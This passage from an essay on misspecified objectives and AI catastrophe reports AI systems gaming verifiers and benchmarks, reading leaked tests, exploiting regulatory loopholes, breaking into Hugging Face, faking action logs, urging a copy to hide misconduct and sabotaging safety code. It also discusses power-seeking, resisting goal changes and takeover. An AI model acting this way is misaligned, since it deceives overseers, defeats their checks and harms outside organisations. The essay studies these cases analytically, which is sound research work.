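Drift penalties also have a weakness, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses mathematically. Suppose a model writes a useless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer 10,000 points. If training raises its frequency to 1%, the average reward rises by 100 points. The KL divergence rises by only about 0.08, less than the drift from keeping the better of two answers, because the model behaves as before in the other 99% of cases. When errors have a heavy tail, there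 are always rarer answers with even larger mistaken rewards. Some policies can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. With light-tailed errors, however, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become more and more useful.

Early stopping avoids this problem only if developers can tell when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. Developers without one have to ask people to judge samples during training. Even then, stopping at the first decline may be too early. In one numerical simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the purpose score rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level, though they warn that the calculation may be unreliable.

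Jessica Taylor proposed a method in 2016 that limits harm without anyone having to locate the peak. A maximiser takes the action with the highest proxy score. Her quantiliser ranks the actions that a trusted starting policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the starting policy was to take each one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so

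expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the starting policy) / q.

If the starting policy causes a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantiliser that picks from the top 1% causes one at most once in 10,000, no matter how wrong the proxy is.

The protection weakens as the required performance rises. If attempts follow a normal distribution, picking from the top 1% gives results about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. To match an expert four standard deviations above the average, a quantiliser would have to pick from the top 1 in 32,000, and could then cause a disaster in up to 3% of attempts. Repeated use also adds to the risk. A thousand independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk, carry a total risk of nearly 10%. A quantiliser is therefore most useful when ordinary behaviour is already very safe and a moderate improvement is enough.

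### Whether to set a general limit

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. Because nobody can write down the true purpose, nobody can measure the tail of the gap between purpose and proxy, so developers can't know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's size so that it can't be optimised much further.

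Maier and colleagues call the strong regime a "plausible default" for such systems, arguing that the proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Not knowing the shape of a tail is no reason to think it is heavy, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. In the one relevant measurement, Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Maier and colleagues also use "strong" to mean that the purpose score falls, which doesn't by itself mean that the result is worse than no optimisation.

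Light-tailed errors would not guarantee that more optimisation pressure keeps helping. They have that effect in the simple model of purpose plus independent error, but Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline under optimisation against learned reward models. Either those reward models had heavier-tailed errors than those Kwa and colleagues measured, or their errors depended on the quality of the answers. The second explanation is quite likely, because training moves a model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

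The argument from ignorance works better as a case for caution than as a prediction. A developer who can't rule out a breaking point has a reason to increase optimisation slowly. But a limit is hard to set without knowing where the breaking point is, because nobody can tell whether a given margin is large enough or needlessly gives up useful capability. A general limit on optimisation would also restrict systems on tasks such as proving a stated theorem, where a proof checker leaves very little error to exploit.

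The main alternative is to judge the results directly during training and early use, and stop when they get worse. This requires no knowledge of the tail, and it works when damage appears quickly and people can reverse it. Maier and colleagues have a stronger case when damage appears late or is permanent, because monitoring would reveal the breaking point only after the system had passed it.

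## Cases in which AI systems met the objective and missed the purpose

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. Systems from 2025 and 2026 offer a better test of premise 5, because people use them for real work and researchers can now sometimes compare a system's score with an exact measure of what it was supposed to achieve.

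### One task, eight rewards

To study reward hacking properly, researchers need to know the true score, and they rarely do. Gao and colleagues had to use a second neural network as their gold standard. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that a program can score exactly. A gate, a short list of rules, allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it is trying to use. A language model then has to explain the gate's decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

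The true score combines precision P, the share of the named features that matter, with recall R, the share of a minimal set that the model named:

2PR / (P + R)

Suppose only three features matter. An explanation that lists just those three scores 1. One that lists eight, including the right three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on this exact score and, in separate runs, on seven degraded versions of it. Before this training, the model scored 0.73 on gates it had not seen. Where the table gives two figures for one setting, they come from two runs.

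| What the verifier rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.84, 0.91 |
| The exact score, from an outdated copy of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
| The exact score, with another language model reading the explanations | 0.87 |
| The exact score, with similar features treated as one | 0.84, 0.81 |
| The exact score, with 5% of features misread | 0.82 |
| The same, with 15% misread | 0.68, 0.65 |
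| The same, with 30% misread | 0.64 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.71 |
| Recall only | 0.69 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.67, 0.64 |

The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. The model learned to pad its explanations because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In one case, it named eight features when only three mattered. In the first of the two runs, the verifier's score reached 0.94 on unseen gates while the true score fell below its starting level. The developers would have been better off not training the model. This is the kind of damage premise 5 predicts, though on a tiny scale.

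Heavy random misreading by the verifier lowered the true score about as much as rewarding padding did. But the verifier that misread at random reported scores well below the true ones, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong, whereas the one that rewarded padding reported near-perfect results.

Rewarding only the right decision failed for another reason. The model soon got every decision right, so all its answers to a question earned the same reward. As a result, it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.

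Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it tended to overrate or underrate explanations. Verifiers that gave wrong scores but ranked explanations nearly correctly did no measurable harm in most runs. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, verifiers that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3).

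The padding recurred in ten further runs with different software and a second model. In all ten, the true score ended lower than after training on the exact score, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors. However, the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and five attempts to explain why it was smaller failed. The team trained only models of up to 4 billion parameters, and only on tasks that involved explaining gates. The experiment therefore shows that a flawed verifier can make a model worse, but not how much worse a large model would become.

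### Tests that honest work can't pass

Coding benchmarks contain similar flaws. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers have widely used to compare models. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the set, because the audit concentrated on suspicious cases. Tests can also accept incorrect solutions, and a study by Rajan (2026), cited by Arunkumar and colleagues, found that this happens in 28.5% of the tasks.

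When a test used in training rejects correct code, a model can earn the reward only by writing code that fits the test's mistake.

ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, deliberately uses tests that contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by violating the specification. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models on 100 of these tasks each, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of them. Some of this may reflect how a model resolves a contradiction. A programmer might also satisfy tests that conflict with the specification, though a good programmer would report the conflict.

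The main experiment in the same paper gave models 89 coding tasks, each with an added folder containing the reference solution and the hidden tests. Software recorded whether a model opened those files, so nobody had to judge its intentions. The models received either no warning or one of four increasingly specific instructions.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
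|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that models should not explore it, but the printed note only explains what the files are for. A model that opened the folder without being warned therefore broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the file and offered to redo the work without it. On the other hand, the software recorded only this kind of shortcut, so models may have cheated in ways that it missed.

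The later columns are better evidence. Explicit instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in four of the five models. But developers can forbid a particular shortcut only if they know about it, so Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition. That warning roughly halved the rate for four models and didn't help with Gemini. Even under an explicit ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned in one run that an instruction not to read the files might still allow it to run them.

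An earlier paper, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), planted shortcuts in 21 text-based games. Models used a shortcut in between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of runs, averaged over four types of shortcut. They generally cheated more as the games became harder. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, and two of the five models tested this way cheated less.

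When models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games, those that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior addictive. A simpler explanation is that the hard part of cheating is finding the answer file, and a model that remembers the file's location doesn't have to search again.

### A measurement and a break-in

Cheating can make it difficult to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and did so more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

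| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than 23 times the lowest, although they describe the same model on the same tasks. Someone who saw only the automatic scores would get the highest figure and might greatly overestimate what the model could do without cheating.

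About two weeks after METR published these figures, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this developed from a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had told tens of thousands of agents to break into practice targets, each through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found each other in the process, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

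METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, but they treated these answers as unusable because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Much of the work that followed went into finding a way to fool this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented.

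This case differs from the hospital rota, where the objective didn't mention cleaning. Here the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. The case therefore supports the earlier point that a model can understand what people want without pursuing it. It is less direct evidence about training, because the break-in happened during an evaluation and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

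The agents' records were so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its investigators.

### Little harm, and mostly found

Most of the cheating described so far harmed nobody outside a test. A padded explanation misleads a researcher, and a copied solution spoils a benchmark result. The exceptions are the attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins at three other organisations that, according to the online post *We need to RL less*, Anthropic's Claude models hacked into. These cases show that agents in a test can harm outsiders, but none comes close to the permanent catastrophe in premise 6.

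METR considers the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because a company that detects and reports cheating would probably notice worse tendencies too. It credits OpenAI with monitoring the model's use inside the company and with not training on the model's written reasoning, since such training would have given the model a reason to hide its intentions.

The same argument makes a future improvement harder to interpret. METR says it could become more concerned if the next models show far less misbehaviour, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Researchers can list only the cases they have found, so no one can tell from the list how many they missed.

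### Written rules as the target

Laws and contracts are also imperfect statements of a purpose, so training that finds gaps in a reward might find gaps in a regulation. To test this, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. In 32 of them, they restored loopholes that people had exploited in real rules before legislators, courts or companies closed them. Training then repeated four steps.

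1. A language model read the rules and the scoring criteria, and wrote several plans for its role, such as a traveller looking for a cheap fare.
2. A second model translated each plan into actions, simulated the results and scored them.
3. Plans that broke a current rule earned nothing. The others earned more the better their results, with a bonus for beating the previous best.
4. The procedure turned each successful loophole into a new rule, which the first model had to obey from then on.

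For 61.25% of the historical fixes, at least one of the trained model's plans relied on the gap that the fix had closed. Of all the loopholes the model found, 90.85% matched a historical fix.

Training explains only part of the result. The same number of plans sampled from the untrained model already covered 53.75% of the fixes. In 20 settings that moved invented loopholes into fictional worlds, sampling did better than training, with 60.6% against 52.1%. The model may also have read about some of the historical loopholes, since news reports and policy documents describe them. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but the fourth step pushed it towards them by banning each successful plan and rewarding the next.

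The scoring also favours broad plans. The plan for the traveller combined so many ticketing tricks that it matched nine of the ten fixes for that setting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model judging the matches may score such plans too highly, though its judgements agreed with people's on 93 of 100 examples.

In the traveller's case, the objective matches the user's wishes reasonably well, since the traveller wants a cheap flight and gets one. But the plan defeats the airline's purpose in writing the rules. A machine can therefore damage what other people care about even when it does exactly what its user wants, and a better statement of that user's wishes wouldn't help.

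Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results "totally unsurprising" in issue 460 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, because the tasks mostly measure ability. He still expects automated systems to overwhelm institutions by exploiting their procedures at scale. This is a prediction, and the simulations did not measure economic damage.

Closing the loopholes one at a time worked poorly. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many new rules banned only the wording of a plan, so the model reworded it and kept the same mechanism. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first success but hardly changed the total number of successes. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged only 37% of the loopholes it had found.

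People who write rules, such as regulators, could run the same search on a draft and fix the loopholes before anyone exploited them, although experts would have to check whether each proposed loophole was real.

### Ability and the spread to other misconduct

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of differing ability on flawed rewards and found that the more capable agents often scored higher on those rewards but lower on the true objective. If reward hacking does grow with ability, today's mostly harmless cases are an early warning of more serious ones.

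Newer results are mixed. One of the small models that Arunkumar and colleagues trained barely exploited the flawed verifier at first, but clearly exploited it after they prepared it better for the task. Across the twelve models in the text games, the link between ability and cheating was weak. The correlation between how often a model cheated and how often it won without cheating was about 0.3, and below 0.1 without the weakest model. In the experiments on regulations, models of the same family with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters found almost identical shares of the historical fixes, 51.9% and 51.6%.

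Two opposing effects could explain this. A more capable model is better at finding shortcuts, but it can also solve more tasks without them. In both experiments with planted shortcuts, models cheated more on harder tasks. Benchmarks keep the tasks fixed, but developers tend to give better models harder work, so cheating could stay common as models improve, even if ability itself doesn't make a model more likely to cheat.

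The evidence is also divided on whether cheating leads to other misconduct. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that had learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks during training. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed much less of the other misconduct. This suggests that the other misconduct depended partly on whether the model had learned to treat cheating as breaking a rule.

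The agents that attacked Hugging Face also went beyond ordinary cheating by looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small faked entries. But in the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about this only in relation to the automatic scorer, not about deceiving people.

Benchmark results also don't suggest a single underlying tendency to cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested four models both with planted files and on ImpossibleBench. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, none of the four cheated more than 2% of the time. A developer who trains one kind of cheating out of a model therefore can't assume that the other kinds are gone.

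### Whether heavy training is the cause

*We need to RL less* blames too much reinforcement learning for models that meet the objective but miss its purpose. Developers get the most improvement from tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which it fails on a single attempt but passes at least once in 64. The post argues that training on these tasks leaves no room for anything but the score, not even good behaviour the model learned earlier. It proposes training on easier tasks, which the model passes about once in four attempts.

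One reader of the post doubted that people would give up a model's persistence, and described how a model had downloaded and read a game's source code to answer a question that nobody on the internet could answer. Another pointed out that nobody seems to have measured whether easier tasks produce less cheating for the same gain in ability. If they don't, a developer who makes up for the easier tasks with more training won't reduce cheating.

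Experiments on small models suggest that the reward matters more than the amount of training. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a program was correct. A model that answered "correct" received a payment b without any check. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the program failed, and received r if a checker confirmed it. If such attempts succeed with probability p, honesty about buggy programs pays better on average when

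p · r > b.

This comparison predicted much of what happened. Across two code models, a logic task and a set of mathematics problems, no run that started above the threshold ended in near-total bluffing, while most that started well below it did. Some runs that started just below it recovered because practice raised p. When the logic task rewarded only answers with valid evidence, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout training.

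Raising r without limit isn't a solution. At three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

The formula also supports part of the post's argument. If an honest attempt succeeds once in four tries, the reward for success has to be more than four times the reward for a bluff to make honesty the better choice. If it succeeds once in 64 tries, the reward has to be more than 64 times as large, and on an impossible task no reward is enough. Hard tasks therefore make cheating attractive whenever the verifier leaves a way to cheat. But Arunkumar and colleagues trained for the same 150 steps with every verifier, and the exact score made the model more accurate while the flawed one made it pad its explanations, so the amount of training is not harmful in itself.

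These experiments used models far smaller than those that attacked Hugging Face, and Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unverified claims. Outsiders lack the evidence to settle the dispute for the largest models. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which would require extensive access to a developer's records.

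Developers can reduce cheating without knowing its exact cause. They can remove impossible tasks, check a verifier's rankings before training on it, and reward precision as well as completeness. AI may do some of this work. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures targeted in their study. This is evidence that deliberate effort can reduce reward hacking and similar faults, at least once people have noticed them and can tell an automated researcher what to fix.

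## From a missed purpose to a catastrophe

Most failures researchers have recorded so far did little harm, and people usually noticed and repaired the damage. According to premise 6, such failures become catastrophic and permanent once a system has enough reach. That could happen if one powerful system took control, if many ordinary systems gradually displaced human decisions, or if somebody deliberately gave a system a harmful objective.

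*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses two reference points to separate a catastrophe from an ordinary loss. The baseline value is what the future would be worth if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value is what it would be worth if events had no connection with what people want, much as if the benefits of past human effort had disappeared. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the future's value slightly below the baseline, while a catastrophe lowers it much of the way to the orthogonal value. Duration matters too, because these values add up all future periods, with later ones counting for less. If each period counts 1% less than the one before, losing a unit of value in every period reduces the total by 100 times as much as losing it only in the first.

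Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. The loss of influence could happen while people stayed alive and prosperous. They argue that evidence for one step towards such an outcome doesn't establish the next. Even an unprecedented global disaster would leave scattered populations with some chance to adapt, so anyone who argues that it would cause extinction also has to explain why adaptation would fail.

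A missed purpose can lead to any of these outcomes only if four other conditions are met. The system, or group of systems, must have wide reach, such as control of money, computers or infrastructure. It must pursue its objective long enough to use that reach, and it must have a reason to resist correction. Everyone else must also fail to stop it. OpenAI's boat-racing agent met none of these conditions, since it could affect only the game and its developers could end the game whenever they liked.

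Disagreements about the four additions multiply. If each addition is 50% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6%, but at 90% each it is about 66%. Expert opinion is at least as widely spread. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, mentions writers who expect extinction by default, one who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and others who doubt that the risk is significant.

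### Why a system might seek power

The best-known account of why a system would resist correction relies on instrumental goals, which Steve Omohundro described in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove theorems. Bales and colleagues point out that money would help, because it could pay for computers or research assistants. Better reasoning and staying in operation would also help. The same things would help a machine that made paperclips or predicted the weather.

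Another instrumental goal is to keep the final goal unchanged. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines asking a paperclip-making machine to protect ecosystems instead. The machine can judge the switch only by its current goal, and switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it declines. Häggström allows for exceptions. Switching would lead to more paperclips if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip in its way unless the first machine switched, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 if it did.

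The list of instrumental goals doesn't apply to every machine. A machine whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money. Peter Salib argues that a machine might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor, the same problem people face when they build machines.

A more basic objection is that something can be useful without being worth the effort. Grace observes that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but that the effort required is far too great for her to consider it. Whether takeover serves a goal therefore depends on how much it would help and how much effort it would take.

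Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing a limited task, such as designing a bridge, by ordinary means. It could instead try to seize control of its surroundings. Success would guarantee completion, but people would shut the system down if it failed, so the attempt makes sense only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. Now suppose the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and that ordinary work would produce a million while control of the world's factories would produce a trillion. Trying to seize the factories would raise the expected number of paperclips even if the chance of success were only slightly better than one in a million.

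Open-ended objectives are therefore much more dangerous than limited ones when takeover is difficult. The difference shrinks as takeover becomes easier, because a system that was certain to succeed would gain something from takeover with either kind of objective. Time limits on the objective also matter. As Grace notes, a player who cares only about the current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources. People rarely plan a century ahead, so developers may have little commercial reason to train systems that plan that far ahead.

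In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that the best strategies for most goals involve seeking power. For example, imagine an agent that can either switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. The best of the four outcomes is among those three in 75% of possible rankings, so for most rankings the best strategy is to stay on.

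This result is based on a count of possible goals, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Bales and colleagues, drawing on Ben Goertzel, note that people's intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain the goals systems end up with. They find the same weakness in some of Dmitri Gallow's results against instrumental goals, which also assume that a machine's desires are a random sample. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that the leading theorems support the fear of AI systems disempowering humanity. The example above involves no disempowerment, since an agent that prefers to stay on in a world with four outcomes hasn't taken anything from anyone.

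### Whether training produces such goals

In 2022 Turner challenged another assumption behind the danger claim, that a system trained with reward will seek reward. He argued that reward is a signal that changes the system during training and need not become its goal. For example, a robot rewarded for dropping litter in a bin might come to pursue getting litter into bins, or it might only acquire habits that usually put litter there. Training doesn't guarantee that it will seek reward, let alone plan to seize the computer that issues it.

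If Turner is right, nobody can read a system's objective and know what it will pursue. The hospital rota ended up with no cleaning because a program searched directly for the highest score, and a trained network may not search that way. The theorems of Marklund and colleagues also assume a system that exactly maximises its objective.

This weakens the inference from an incomplete objective to a system that maximises it, but it doesn't make the system safe. A goal that nobody chose could still conflict with what people want, as goal misgeneralisation shows. Some trained systems also act to influence their scores, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. One such case doesn't refute Turner's claim, which is about what training must produce.

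Grace doubts that useful systems need to be maximisers. She imagines a household robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for a strange new way to do so. She places such systems on a spectrum from a thermostat to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. If machines near the far end are hard to use without great destruction, buyers have a reason to choose less extreme ones.

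Grace accepts that they may still go further than is good for everyone else, because some of the damage falls on other people. Developers also have a commercial reason to build systems with goals. Joseph Carlsmith argues that such systems will be better at complex real-world tasks, and that training on those tasks might produce goals even if nobody intended it. Eric Drexler replies that developers can build advanced systems without goals.

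One theory predicts that a system with inconsistent preferences will repair them and so come to resemble a maximiser. Grace offers a counterexample. A system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Repairs could still work more often than they fail, but nobody has measured how often they work.

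### A law about extreme optimisation

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the fear of a single powerful optimiser in its most general form. Their weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme would end in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true. It is "weak" because it concerns only the limit of ever stronger optimisation, so someone who thinks AI will never come near that limit can accept it.

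They set out a typical argument for the law and ask what a model, such as a game or a simulated world, would need in order to test each premise.

| Premise of the argument | What a model needs to test it | A model that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect | "Human" and "harm" must not be basic building blocks | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
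| An imperfect goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings | The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Some outcome represents extinction | The boat-racing game, where at most one captain dies |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent | At least one way round them | A model of Earth built inside the computer game Minecraft |

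For the last premise, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose owners have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, copy its software to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or use some effect its designers didn't know about. Modelling the restrictions as outside the simulated world, where the agent can't touch them, means assuming from the start that they will hold.

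Researchers can prove something with a model only if it is also simple enough for experts to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal, as some forms of poker are. The real world meets all the other conditions but not this one, and each of those makes a model harder to solve. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that a model rich enough to be informative may be too complex to analyse. Experiments may not help either, because they could require building the dangerous system. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to reveal the risk even if it is real.

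The content platform in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work is an example of this. Community well-being is a basic quantity in their model, so the mathematics can show what happens after a designer leaves it out, but not whether a designer could have defined it.

Kovarik and colleagues also doubt that the law would stop applying if people kept correcting the objective. They argue that continually training a system on human feedback can amount to giving it the long-term objective of maximising human approval.

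The law offers little practical guidance, however, because it doesn't specify the level of capability at which people should worry, and no amount of safe experience with limited systems could refute it. Kovarik and colleagues see more promise in splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle. Researchers have already studied some of these parts this way, such as how large the errors of reward models become at the extremes.

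### Whether intelligence would improve the goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the usual argument for existential risk contains a logical mistake. As Häggström restates it, the argument has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

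Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goal and would realise that it shouldn't kill everyone to win at Go.

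Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent Go player could think about ethics and work out that killing people violates the Ten Commandments, but it would have no reason to care, because its goal is to win at Go. Ethical insight would change its behaviour only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them.

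He concedes that if all three claims held, most of his case for stable goals would fail, and that part of his reasoning is circular because it assumes stable goals are possible. He is sceptical of the claims but doesn't rule them out, so he treats them as lowering the risk without removing it. Even if true, they might not protect people. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace human brains with matter that produced more of it per kilogram.

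Häggström's argument is stronger, because a machine that plans well enough to defeat attempts to stop it is dangerous whether or not it counts as generally intelligent. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of machines. There is now a little evidence from AI as well. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though far from superintelligent, recognised that the attack was unethical and carried on.

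### Overpowering everyone else

Greater intelligence might not give an AI enough power to take over. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who struggles to get a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from knowledge and cooperation that societies have built up. The first atomic bombs took about 100,000 people several years, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to produce better weapons by itself. It would also face people with their own AI tools, and it might have no property, legal rights or trust.

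Bales and colleagues describe three ways in which AI systems could nevertheless gain power. They could become far more capable than the cleverest people. They could become very numerous, because software is easy to copy. Or people could hand them power voluntarily, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Much of Grace's objection no longer holds if AI systems are numerous and the copies cooperate, which the Hugging Face attack suggests they sometimes will.

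A takeover by one system, or by many copies of it, requires premises 1 to 3, because the system must surpass people at planning and acting in the real world. It also requires premise 5, all four additions, and a goal that conflicts with human interests, which could come from an incomplete objective (premise 4) or from goal misgeneralisation. The strongest evidence against this scenario would be capable agents that worked for months with real money and access and passed up chances to gain control, even when they had reason to believe nobody was watching. Good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence, because a system planning to resist correction would also behave well until it could succeed.

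### How close is close enough

Grace also questions whether a slightly wrong objective would be fatal. People's values differ, but few people regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as equivalent to extinction. A range of objectives must therefore be acceptable, and the question is whether training produces one of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. If a designer left out only boredom, the machine might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators that have learned from many photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

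The hospital rota shows that both of them can be right. The purpose was to maximise √(xy), where x is hours of treatment and y is hours of cleaning, out of 100 hours in total. Suppose the program instead maximises x^a · y^(1−a), which includes both activities but weights them wrongly unless a is 0.5. The best rota for that objective has 100a hours of treatment.

| Weight on treatment (a) | Treatment | Cleaning | Purpose: √(xy) |
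|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 45 | 49.7 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 30 | 45.8 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A small error in the weights loses less than 1% of the value, while omitting cleaning loses all of it. The objective 0.55x + 0.45y has the same weights as the second row, yet each hour that the program moves to treatment raises the score, so it removes all the cleaning. This objective includes everything that matters and weights it almost correctly, but it fails because it doesn't reflect that cleaning becomes more valuable as it becomes scarce. The harm therefore depends on the kind of error as well as its size.

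The comparison with faces has a similar limit. An image generator produces typical examples of what it has seen, but a system that searched for the image a face detector scored highest might find one unlike any photograph. Grace's argument is therefore stronger for systems that mostly imitate people than for systems under heavy optimisation pressure. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think disaster overwhelmingly likely.

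### Losing control gradually

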